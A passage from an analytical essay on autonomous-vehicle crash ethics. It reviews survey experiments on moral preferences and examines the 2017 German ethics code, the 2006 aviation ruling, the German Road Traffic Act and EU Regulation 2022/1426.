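Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used the same three roles in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* and also varied how long people had to think. In their first study, one passenger faced one pedestrian, and participants had either 5 or 30 seconds to answer. Among the 609 people in the analysis, 21.5% of those given 5 seconds chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. In a second study, the car was heading for the barrier rather than the pedestrian. The answers hardly changed, so a preference for or against swerving could not alone explain them.

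The third study added a second passenger, so that killing the pedestrian would save more people than it killed. Of the unhurried participants, 42% to 60% now chose to kill the pedestrian, depending on their role, compared with 4% to 29% of hurried ones. Frank and colleagues conclude that people who answer quickly follow a deontological rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, while people with time to think become more utilitarian.

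This result calls for caution because the survey software let people overrun the time limit. The researchers therefore removed hurried participants who took more than about seven seconds and unhurried ones who took less. This excluded 198 of the 807 people in the first study, and the two remaining groups may have differed in how quickly they naturally make decisions. The unhurried participants were also not consistently utilitarian, since only about half of them saved the two passengers.

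The seventh study was better controlled. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 dilemmas in each of the three roles, and the software enforced the time limits. Frank and colleagues report each influence as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of killing the pedestrians. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 3 would raise a 50% chance (odds of 1) to 75% (odds of 3). The last column of the table shows the resulting chance for a dilemma in which half of the participants would otherwise have killed the pedestrians.

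| Change in the dilemma | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Four passengers instead of one | 4.59 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crosses on red | 3.63 | 78% |
| Participant is the passenger, not the pedestrian | 2.87 | 74% |
| Two passengers instead of one | 2.24 | 69% |
| Child among the passengers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Five seconds to decide instead of sixty | 0.71 | 42% |
| Four pedestrians instead of one | 0.21 | 17% |

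The analysis appears to treat 10,752 choices by 128 people as independent, so the figures are less certain than the paper's narrow margins suggest. The large effects are still informative. Time pressure mattered less than it had online, while a pedestrian crossing on red mattered more than one extra passenger and almost as much as three. An earlier online study found that people protected pedestrians who crossed on red, but participants probably thought the red light in the picture was for the car.

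Responsibility also seems to explain an odd result from the fifth study, in which 302 Americans saw the passenger in the front or the back of the car. Among people in the passenger's role, 18.4% killed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front and 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. The car drove itself in both cases, but the person in front looked like a driver, and participants were apparently more willing to harm someone who looked like a driver. If a vehicle were programmed only to minimise harm, neither the seat nor the colour of the light would affect its choice.

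### Chances instead of certain deaths

The studies up to this point told participants exactly who would die. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury. In four experiments, 681 Americans programmed a simulated car that comes upon five pedestrians in a tunnel and must either hit them or endanger the driver by hitting the wall.

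In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians had the same chance of injury, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Hitting the wall always meant one-fifth as many expected injuries as hitting the pedestrians, so a utilitarian would always choose it, but the 94 participants became less willing to do so as the chance of injury rose. The second experiment, with 276 participants, varied the two chances separately. People were more willing to hit the wall when doing so was less dangerous for the driver and when the pedestrians were in greater danger.

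In the third experiment, 111 people could set a threshold for how much danger the pedestrians had to be in before the car would turn towards the wall. If hitting the wall gives the driver a 50% chance of injury, a utilitarian would set the threshold at 10%, because a 10% chance of injury for each of five pedestrians adds up to the same expected harm. The average threshold rose with the danger to the driver but always stayed below it. On average, participants therefore gave the driver less weight than five pedestrians, though possibly more than one. This average may not describe many individuals, because de Melo and colleagues recorded a threshold of 0 for people who always chose the wall and 100 for people who never did. A mixture of the two groups could produce a moderate average even if nobody chose a moderate threshold.

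The fourth experiment returned to the social dilemma. Before choosing, 200 participants read either that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall or that few had. The percentages were invented, and so were the three other "drivers" whose decisions participants saw afterwards. People who believed that others chose the wall were more likely to choose it too. But many chose it even when they believed that most others did not, which the theory of social dilemmas does not predict for purely self-interested people. People may therefore be reluctant to buy a self-sacrificing car partly because they expect that nobody else will buy one.

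In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied how much room a vehicle gives others in ordinary traffic, rather than how it behaves in emergencies. Their German participants saw an automated car between two other vehicles and could move it left or right in 99 steps. A collision would kill everyone involved. It was very unlikely, but became more likely as the car moved from the middle towards either vehicle.

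On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash so that, if one happened, it would probably kill fewer people. The shift was small. The regression estimates imply that with five people on one side and one on the other, participants moved the car about eight or nine steps further than when the sides were equal. People gave cyclists a little more room than a car with one occupant, and fragility cannot be the reason, since every collision was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that one could justify the difference because cyclists pose less danger to others.

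The shift was about as large when participants imagined themselves inside the automated car, although moving it away from the middle made their own death more likely. They seem to have understood this risk, because when the researchers asked 51 of them where they would be safest, they placed the car almost exactly in the middle. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may be weaker when people face small risks instead of certain death.

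This is plausible, because giving up a tiny amount of safety is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life. But participants said where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. Respondents in the American surveys also approved of sacrifice in principle, but became reluctant when they had to imagine buying the car. The sample is also less representative than it sounds, since only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who began the survey passed its two comprehension questions.

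### Judging a human driver and a machine

Another worry is that people may apply different moral standards to machines. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) showed crashes that had already happened to 360 Germans in one experiment and 755 in a second. Some participants read that a human driver had made the decision, and others read that an automated vehicle had. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

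| Decision (second experiment) | Human driver | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the person inside, save five pedestrians | 4.18 | 3.71 |
| Kill five pedestrians, save the person inside | 2.47 | 1.91 |

People ranked the decisions in the same order whether a person or the vehicle had made them, preferring those that saved more lives, but they consistently rated the vehicle lower. Another group in the second experiment read that the driving system was called "Alina". The name alone closed nearly half of the gap in average ratings, which suggests that much of the gap reflects unease about machines rather than a considered view about crashes.

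Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, found a less uniform pattern in China. Their participants rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for a human driver or an AI to make the decision, both before and after learning what the decision was. In the first experiment, with 254 people, the car could hit two pedestrians or swerve into one. Human drivers averaged 4.02 for swerving and 3.03 for staying in their lane, while the AI averaged 2.94 for swerving and 2.43 for staying. Dong and colleagues call staying in the lane the deontological choice, though Foot's reasoning about the tram driver favours the swerve.

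In their second experiment, with 269 people, the only way to save the two pedestrians was to drive off a cliff and kill the driver. The average rating of a human driver who saved himself fell from 4.03 to 2.92 once participants learned what he had done. The rating of an AI that saved its driver rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Participants also felt more gratitude and less anger and contempt towards this AI than towards the human who made the same choice. When the AI sacrificed its driver, they felt more anger, contempt and disgust towards it than towards a driver who sacrificed himself. Overall, participants did not clearly prefer an AI that saved the two pedestrians to one that saved the driver.

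People can reasonably treat the two cases differently, because a driver who goes off the cliff gives up his own life, whereas the AI gives up somebody else's. The German researchers looked for such a difference in their larger second experiment but found none. The studies differed in country, wording and what participants rated, so it is unclear whether people want machines to be as utilitarian as human drivers when a passenger's life is at stake.

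### People who work on the vehicles

Most survey participants have never had to specify how a car behaves. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on automated vehicles and three worked for regulators. They presented two crash dilemmas. In one, a vehicle comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After an expert answered, the interviewers changed the details, for instance by adding people or placing someone on the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the expert still agreed with the first answer.

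Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, some for practical reasons. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to steer towards the individual. Ten thought the rules of the road mattered most. Ten appealed to who had created or accepted the risk, and eight of these refused to let the vehicle mount the pavement however many occupants it would save, because the occupants had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian had not. Five wanted to consider whether the victims were good people or valuable to society, which the ethics codes would plainly forbid. Three insisted that the vehicle must protect its occupants.

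The experts' views were not much more settled than the public's. Thirteen kept their answers to both dilemmas, but eight changed both and eleven wavered without settling on an answer. Six avoided the question, one of them by saying that if the technology often had to toss coins, we should stop using it. The interviewers followed up each answer differently, so the counts show which reasons experts give but not how strongly they would weigh one reason against another. Still, a striking number of people close to the engineering cited traffic rules and responsibility, which many of the public surveys left out.

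Milford and colleagues suggest that some experts may count lives when all the victims are pedestrians but protect themselves when they imagine being in the car. They cite a 2023 survey by Sui of 460 people, who preferred an algorithm that worked this way, both as a design and as a purchase. Such an algorithm would make buyers more comfortable by moving the danger onto people outside the car, which is the opposite of what the eight experts wanted.

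### Answering for everyone who might be hit

Much of the public's apparent disagreement with ethics codes over personal characteristics comes from forcing people to choose whom a car should spare. A code states what a vehicle may take into account, and when Bigman and Gray asked people which kind of car to allow on the road, nearly nine in ten rejected the one that considered age, sex and status. It is less clear whether people would accept a ban on considering age, since visitors to the Moral Machine still favoured the young when they could choose to treat young and old equally.

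The disagreement about numbers is more substantial, because most people still favour the larger group when equal treatment is an option, and even when they imagine being the one who dies. The position from which they answer explains part of this. An observer compares two outcomes, has nothing to lose in either, and can pick the one with fewer deaths. People who write a code have to justify it to everyone it might expose to harm, including those who will be in the smaller group.

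When people imagined being the lone pedestrian in the case with five passengers, about 59% would let the vehicle kill them. They can agree to this for themselves, but a rule based on their answers would also apply to the other 41%, who did not agree to it. A majority that voted for such a rule would be choosing to sacrifice other people, as Thomson's bystander does.

However, the five passengers have not agreed to die either, so consent alone cannot justify a code that protects the pedestrian. The most obvious further reason is that the passengers, unlike her, helped to create the danger by travelling in the car. Many people already give weight to this kind of reason, judging by how they treat pedestrians who cross on red, but they think saving a large enough group matters more.

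## The German ethics code of 2017 and its reasons

In July 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write an ethics code. Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the commission, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that he knew of few if any earlier cases in which a broad group of independent experts had written an ethics code for such vehicles before legislators regulated them. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, explained its reasons, and acknowledged that its members had not agreed on everything (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

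The rules had no legal force of their own. The federal government adopted an action plan to implement them two months later, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a notice by the law firm Bird & Bird. In 2021, parliament wrote some of the rules into an act on autonomous driving.

### The members and their brief

The Commission had 14 members. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The others included a criminal lawyer, a former federal prosecutor, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German Automobile Club, the head of the federation of consumer organisations, and academics working on ethics, software and the effects of technology. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

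The Commission's task was to develop the ethical guidelines needed for automated and connected driving, and crashes were only part of that. Five working groups divided up the subject, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the one on unavoidable harm. The full Commission met five times, tried out experimental vehicles, and in January 2017 heard nine outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on crash dilemmas.

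The Commission did not ask the public. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, does not object to trusting specialists, but he regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed". Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, quote this remark while defending surveys of moral opinion against critics who consider them worthless.

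### The rules on crashes

Several rules are meant to prevent crash dilemmas. Under rule 2, the state may license automated vehicles only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under rule 5, manufacturers should use every technical means of avoiding critical situations, including better brakes and sensors and restricting the vehicles to roads they can handle. They should also design the vehicles to drive defensively.

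Rule 7 gives human life priority when a collision is unavoidable, so a vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The Commission had doubts about making this a general rule, because damage to property can also hurt people, for instance if a tanker spills oil or a city loses power. It adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. When no person is in danger, the Commission would protect highly developed animals before property of calculable value.

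The Commission was not willing to reason this way when choosing between one human life and another. Rule 8 states that such decisions depend on the particular situation, including how the people involved behave, and that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The rule also describes a human driver who kills one person to save several. The driver acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, and a court reaches that verdict afterwards, when it knows the circumstances. The Commission thought such verdicts could not readily be turned into instructions written in advance.

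Paulo and colleagues explain German law with an old case about two shipwrecked sailors. A plank can carry only one of them, and the sailor who reaches it second pushes the other off. His act is illegal, but he goes unpunished because the law would otherwise require him to sacrifice himself. A programmer who writes a crash policy is in no such danger, so she cannot use this excuse.

Rule 9 contains four provisions:

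1. In an unavoidable accident, any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution is strictly prohibited.
2. Offsetting victims against one another is also prohibited.
3. General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
4. Those involved in generating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

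The ban on offsetting and the allowance for general programming are hard to reconcile. The Commission's reasons for wanting both go back to a case about aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* concerned a statute that allowed the armed forces, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people. Parliament had passed the statute after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003, when an armed man circled over the banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. Six people who flew often brought a complaint, arguing that the statute allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

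The Court declared the provision void on two grounds. The first was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons for this purpose. The second was that the provision violated human dignity. Parliament may limit the right to life by law, but any such law must respect dignity, which is inviolable. According to the Court, dignity generally forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object". The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shoots the aircraft down, it decides unilaterally whether they will live, and they are "killed as a means to save others".

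The Court rejected all the replies from the government's side. It called the idea that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". The government's side argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The Court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that in practice nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed. It also refused to regard them as part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

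The Court also counted uncertainty against the statute. An association of pilots had told it that interceptor pilots often cannot know what is happening on board the other aircraft, so the order to fire might come too early and be based on mistaken facts.

The Court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board. The attackers chose to create the danger and can end it at any time by turning away. Holding them responsible for that choice treats them as people who make decisions rather than as objects.

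### From the aircraft to the road

The ban on distinguishing by personal characteristics follows quite directly from this ruling. The Court held that everyone has dignity regardless of their characteristics, physical or mental state, accomplishments, social status or life expectancy. That rules out the most plausible utilitarian reason for sparing a child over an old man, that the child has more years to lose. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge say in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) that the code largely reflects the Court's positions on dignity, non-discrimination and equality before the law.

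It is less clear that the ban on offsetting follows. The Commission acknowledged that the ruling was controversial among constitutional lawyers and ethicists, but thought lawmakers should observe it. It also pointed out that whoever orders an airliner shot down knows which people will die, whereas a car's programmer works with probabilities, and nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

The claim that the passengers are "killed as a means" also has a difficulty. Under the test that Thomson considered, the state does not use them, because the shot would save the people on the ground just as well if the aircraft were empty. The Court must therefore have meant, more broadly, that the state disposes of people who are helpless and have done nothing to create the danger. This idea covers the woman on the pavement. Her case is in one way stronger than that of the passengers, because she is safe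 until the vehicle turns towards her, while they would probably have died within minutes anyway.

Shooting down an aircraft will kill nearly everyone on board, and the uncertainty is about whether it is necessary, whereas on the road the harm itself is uncertain. A policy that slightly raises somebody's chance of injury is much less like an execution, and the Court did not treat every danger to innocent people as a violation of dignity. When it discussed aircraft with only attackers on board, it did not forbid shooting them down merely because debris might kill people below. It left the minister to consider that danger in each case.

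The European Court of Human Rights went further in this direction when it accepted the use of gas to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre, although the gas endangered the hostages. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, an article on the German rules, Kirchmair (2023) considers the hostages' real chance of survival decisive. He concedes, however, that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas swerving a car at a bystander is not meant to save the bystander.

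Finally, the German judgment limits what the state may authorise, not what a car company may do, but it still matters for laws that dictate how vehicles must behave. If a law required vehicles to steer towards the smaller group, parliament would be authorising the killing of innocent people in advance, much as it did in the aviation statute. The ruling is therefore a serious obstacle to any law that orders a vehicle to hit a bystander it would otherwise miss. It is a much weaker argument against rules that distribute small risks, such as those on how much room to leave a cyclist.

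### No offsetting, but fewer injuries

The Commission explained its reasoning on numbers in three consecutive paragraphs that are hard to reconcile. The first described software programmed to choose damage to property over injury, injury over death, and the lowest possible number of people injured or killed. The Commission argued that such software could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The policy would then have been in the interests even of the people it later harmed, before anyone could tell who they would be. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk that everyone faces beforehand.

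The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several others. It called killing or seriously injuring people with automated vehicles "wrong without exception" and held that nobody has to sacrifice themselves for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

Suppose a manufacturer installs the software from the Commission's first paragraph. The instruction to hit as few people as possible usually changes nothing, because the vehicle can avoid everyone. But when there are three people in one direction and one in the other, it sends the vehicle towards the one. If offsetting is forbidden even in an emergency, the software is not allowed to do this. The permission would then cover little more than braking hard and steering into empty space, which nobody thought was forbidden.

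The Commission offered one way to resolve this in a passage about liability. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took all reasonable steps to minimise the risk. By analogy, a company could install software that reduces injuries overall even though each death it causes is still a wrong. The analogy helps to separate what a company may build from what happens to a particular victim, but it is limited because the airbag kills by malfunctioning, while software that steers towards the smaller group is working as its designers intended.

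In the third paragraph, the Commission considered a possible exception for cases where several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. It seemed reasonable in such cases to demand the course of action in which the fewest people die. The members had not fully agreed on this question, and they recommended further study.

They did not specify who has to be in danger already. On a narrow reading, the exception covers a vehicle that is sliding towards three people and can still steer so that it hits only one of them. This puts nobody new in danger, and even a strict opponent of offsetting might accept it. Kirchmair applies the passage more widely, to cases like Kohler's, in which the driver has people on every side. If the exception also covered people who were safe until the vehicle turned, nothing would be left of the ban.

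Even the narrow reading is hard to derive from the aviation ruling. The airline passengers were also already in imminent danger, and the Court still refused to let the state kill them to save a larger number of people. A defender of the exception would have to argue that steering a car that will hit someone in any case differs from firing a missile. That argument is close to Foot's view of the tram driver and may well be right, but it concerns doing harm rather than dignity.

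Hilgendorf, who led the group on unavoidable harm, seems to have felt this difficulty too. In a passage Kirchmair quotes, he suspects that the idea that one life counts as much as infinitely many can last only while such decisions "remain textbook fictions".

### The passenger's life

The Commission also protected the passenger, although the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people appears to put him at a disadvantage because he is in the vehicle that creates the danger. It imagined a car on a hillside road with several children playing in front of it. A human driver could decide to go over the cliff and die. In an automated car, a programmer would have decided for the passenger, and even a correct decision would not be his own. The Commission feared that people would then no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death, and that the state might prescribe the right way to die.

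The commission concluded that the law should not oblige the user of a vehicle to give up his life for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It also repeated that those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not. These principles conflict in the hillside case, at least if children playing in the road count as uninvolved. Either the passenger, who did not make the decision, or the children, who had no part in the journey, will die.

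The objection about self-government is also weaker than it looks, because the programmer still decides for the passenger, and for the children too, if the software keeps the car on the road. The objection would support letting passengers choose a setting before they set off, but the children would still have no say.

### The three options under the code

Some of the rules are easy to apply to the vehicle that rounds a bend and encounters three pedestrians in its lane. Rule 5 implies that it should have approached the bend slowly enough to stop within the distance it could see. If it still cannot stop, it must ignore the people's ages. If nobody were on board, rule 7 would require it to hit the barrier, because that would damage only property.

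If the car is carrying a passenger, the only option the code clearly rules out is steering onto the pavement. The woman walking home there is the clearest example of an uninvolved person, and the car may not hit her to save the three people in the road or its passenger.

The choice between the lane and the barrier depends on what the barrier would do to the passenger. If the belt and airbag would probably limit the harm to an injury, while the three pedestrians would die, the Commission's preference for injury over death favours the barrier. The passenger would be taking a risk rather than sacrificing his life. If the barrier were certain to kill him, the code would not settle the choice clearly. It does not impose self-sacrifice, which favours staying in the lane, but it also protects uninvolved people, which favours the barrier if the pedestrians count as uninvolved. The Commission never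 defined "uninvolved". The word could cover everyone outside a vehicle, or it could exclude people who stepped into the road and so helped to create the danger.

Without the barrier, the code would require the vehicle to brake in its lane and probably kill three people instead of one. In this case the code differs most from harm minimisation and from the choices of most participants in the Osnabrück experiments, who drove onto the pavement to spare a group.

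### The rules beside the measured preferences

In 2018, Awad and colleagues compared some of their results with the code, which they then considered the only official attempt to guide such choices. The table extends their comparison. Its worldwide effects are the figures Paulo and colleagues give for the Moral Machine, and the shares of choices are calculated from them.

| Preference | Effect | Share of choices | Position of the code | Result |
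|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | Requires it | Agreement |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% | Bans offsetting, but may allow general programming that reduces injuries | Partly open |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 75% | Forbids it | Conflict |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% | No explicit rule | Silence |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% | Forbids it | Conflict, but only in forced choices |

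On species the agreement is simple. The Moral Machine did not test the Commission's further view that animals should come before property.

Awad and colleagues say that rule 9 leaves open whether a vehicle may sacrifice a few people to save many, and that the public would strongly support programming it to do so. The claim about the public holds up well. Paulo and colleagues report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% of participants still wanted to save more lives when they could instead choose a car that ignored the difference in numbers. The claim about rule 9 is only half right, because the rule bans offsetting before it allows general programming. The comparison also misses the sharpest disagreement, because the Moral Machine's pedestrians are all crossing the road. Visitors never had to decide whether to drive at somebody on the pavement, which is what the code most clearly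 forbids.

The code and public preferences conflict most directly over age. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who deny children special protection will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a vehicle first sacrifices a child, though they don't argue that policymakers must give in to the public. Policymakers can find an explanation in the aviation ruling, but the backlash is harder to predict. With the more neutral wording of Bigman and Gray's second study, 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age and 38.8% wanted it to save the young, so the ban probably has more support than the Moral Machine suggests. But people who favor equal treatment in a survey may change their minds when they hear that a particular child has died.

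Bigman and Gray showed that the conflict over status mostly disappears when people can choose equal treatment. The code doesn't list status among its examples of personal features, but its ban covers any such feature, and the Constitutional Court explicitly mentioned social status.

Lawfulness is the hardest to classify. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt whether obeying the law in a given situation is a personal characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. There is a good reason to treat it differently, since crossing on red is something a person does, not a characteristic they have in every situation, as age is. The aviation ruling offers some support for counting such behaviour, because the Court allowed the state to hold attackers responsible for a danger they had chosen to create. But a person who crosses on red has not attacked anyone, and may be a child or may have misread the signal.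 The Commission did not take the large step from holding hijackers responsible to letting a car aim at jaywalkers.

The German rule on uninvolved people protects those who did not help to create the danger, and one can accept it without thinking that a jaywalker deserves less protection than anybody else. Awad and colleagues infer from differences between countries in tolerance of illegal crossing that the rule may not suit every country, but this does not follow.

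### A misread problem and a defensible caution

The Commission wrote that lawyers know crash dilemmas as the "trolley problem", and cited Welzel's article about a runaway freight wagon. Kirchmair objects that this confuses Welzel's question about blame with Foot and Thomson's puzzle, and that neither was about what a legislature should prescribe in advance for thousands of vehicles.

He is right about the label, but the mistake did less damage than one might expect, because Rule 8 itself warns against turning a judgment of one frightened driver into a program, which is the inference the confusion could lead to. Kirchmair's objection to the use of the aviation case is more serious. He argues that hijacked aircraft are a misleading model for traffic, because the state would be killing people deliberately, whereas a vehicle usually compares the chances of avoiding harm in different directions.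 An absolute ban designed for deliberate killing may therefore forbid too much. He also objects that silence about numbers leaves the decision to manufacturers, since the software must be programmed to respond in some way.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* is more favorable to the code. It interprets the code to mean that crash dilemmas are so complex and unpredictable that programming an answer would be futile even if ethicists found one. On this interpretation, developers should put all their effort into avoiding crashes, and an independent body should study and learn from the fatal ones that still happen, as rule 8 proposes.

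This does not answer Kirchmair's complaint about leaving the decision to manufacturers. The errors that a vehicle can make are a better defence of the Commission's caution. A vehicle that swerves at one person to save three must be right that there are three, that it cannot stop, that they will not jump clear, and that the one will not be hurt worse than expected. If it is wrong about any of this, it may kill a bystander for nothing. Braking in its own lane requires far less prediction and puts nobody new in danger. The Commission knew that no vehicle in 2017 could reliably assess the impact of an accident, and the Constitutional Court had made a similar argument about orders to fire.

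This defence is strongest for the woman on the pavement and much weaker when everyone within reach is already in the vehicle's path, which is roughly where the Commission's own consensus ended. It also depends on how well vehicles can see and predict. If they improve until such errors are rare, the only argument left for banning a swerve at her will be that it wrongs her, however many people it saves.

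## What binding law now requires of vehicles

In 2021, the German parliament turned part of the Commission's code into law. It adopted the priority for human life and the ban on using personal characteristics, but not the ban on offsetting lives or the protection of uninvolved people. A European regulation with similar wording followed in 2022. Both bind manufacturers, but neither settles what a vehicle should do when it must steer toward either three people or one.

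### The German act

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, has covered regular driverless operation since 2021. Section 1e(2) requires driverless vehicles to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers and to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
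2. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different legal interests, it takes account of their importance, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If it will endanger human lives whichever way it goes, it provides for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

Legal interests are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property, so under the second condition a vehicle must hit a parked car rather than a person. Parliament last amended the act in May 2026, but these conditions still match the 2021 bill word for word.

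The act's third condition is narrower than the Commission's code, which bans distinctions by personal characteristics in every unavoidable accident. The act bans them only when lives are in danger. If a vehicle were moving too slowly to kill anyone, the act would not expressly stop it from sparing an old man because his bones break easily. This gap hardly matters on an ordinary street, because most collisions at normal speed endanger a pedestrian's life.

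The conditions apply only to vehicles that drive themselves within an area the authorities have approved. A car whose driver may look away but must take over on request falls under other sections of the act, which do not mention crash dilemmas.

To get a permit, the manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the conditions. The vehicle's owner must store data about every accident, near-accident and unplanned swerve, including speed, position and acceleration. These data would help an investigator reconstruct what the vehicle did, but would be less help in explaining why, because the act's list does not expressly include the paths that the software considered and rejected.

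A 2022 government ordinance specifies that a vehicle must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers no one inside or outside it. The ordinance also forbids prioritizing occupants over people outside the vehicle when the lives of both are at stake. Some lawyers call this prohibition the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first.

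### Whether a number is a personal characteristic

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), explains the third condition and lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. These describe an individual, whereas being one of three people in a lane depends on where the other two are standing. A vehicle that counts people is therefore not weighting them by personal characteristics, in the ordinary meaning of the words.

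Parliament may have left out the ban on offsetting lives because it thought the constitution already imposed one. The Bundesregierung wrote that any legal rule on crash dilemmas must respect human dignity, which is usually read in Germany as forbidding such offsetting. But the drafters may equally have wanted to leave the matter open, since they copied the code's ban on using personal characteristics without the ban on offsetting that directly follows it. The reasons given for the clause do not explain the omission, so neither inference is secure.

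It is also unclear how a constitutional ban would apply to a car company, since the aviation ruling limits what the state may authorise. If the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit for software that steers a vehicle at a bystander to save three others, one could argue that the state has authorised the killing in advance. A manufacturer would reply that the authority only confirms that the vehicle meets the technical conditions.

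The first condition, on reducing harm, probably does not require vehicles to hit the smaller group, though someone might argue that it does because one death is less harm than three. The condition's wording is brief and general. The Bundesregierung thought that a law could not regulate individual dilemmas in advance, because any list would have gaps, and preferred a general framework for programming. The drafters are therefore unlikely to have meant to settle the most disputed dilemma without mentioning it.

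### The European regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies directly in every member state. It sets the conditions for approving automated driving systems in vehicles that operate within a set area, in vehicles that follow a fixed route, and in cars that park themselves. Under point 2.1.1 of Annex II, a vehicle in an emergency must brake or swerve to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and must "minimise risks to safety" for its occupants and other road users. Three further points deal with people who cannot all be kept safe:

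| Point | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1 | The system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" | Binding |
| 2.1.1.2 | Protection of life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protection of life inside | Binding |
| 2.1.2 | The vulnerability of road users "should be taken into account" | Recommended |

Under point 2.1.1.2, a manufacturer may not rank pedestrians below passengers. It may treat them equally, and the wording does not prohibit ranking pedestrians higher. Under the Commission's code, by contrast, nobody has to sacrifice himself for others.

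These points all apply to emergencies. The rules for normal driving govern how much room a vehicle leaves when it overtakes a cyclist. They require "appropriate distances" and give the highest priority to protecting human life, but this offers little guidance when moving away from the cyclist brings the passenger closer to a lorry. The law therefore settles even less about how to distribute everyday risk than about emergency dilemmas.

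*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It revised some definitions and test procedures and added an annex on automated parking. It did not change Annex II, so the crash rules in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026 are those of 2022. The new annex requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions. This is realistic in a car park, where the speed limit for these systems is at most 30 km/h and a manufacturer can set it lower.

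Under the German Road Traffic Act, a vehicle with a European approval must still meet the conditions in section 1e(2) before it can operate in Germany.

There has been little opportunity to test these requirements. The European Commission notes that manufacturers can currently register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type per year, and it is lifting this limit for automated parking first. *Autonomes Fahren*, a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), found in May 2026 that many German cities were running trials but driverless vehicles had not reached the country's roads in significant numbers. Mercedes and BMW had announced that they would stop offering less advanced systems, which need a driver on standby, citing high costs and low demand.

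### Vulnerable people and equal lives

The European regulation appears to contradict itself. It forbids weighting by personal characteristics but recommends considering vulnerability, even though old age and poor health can make people vulnerable.

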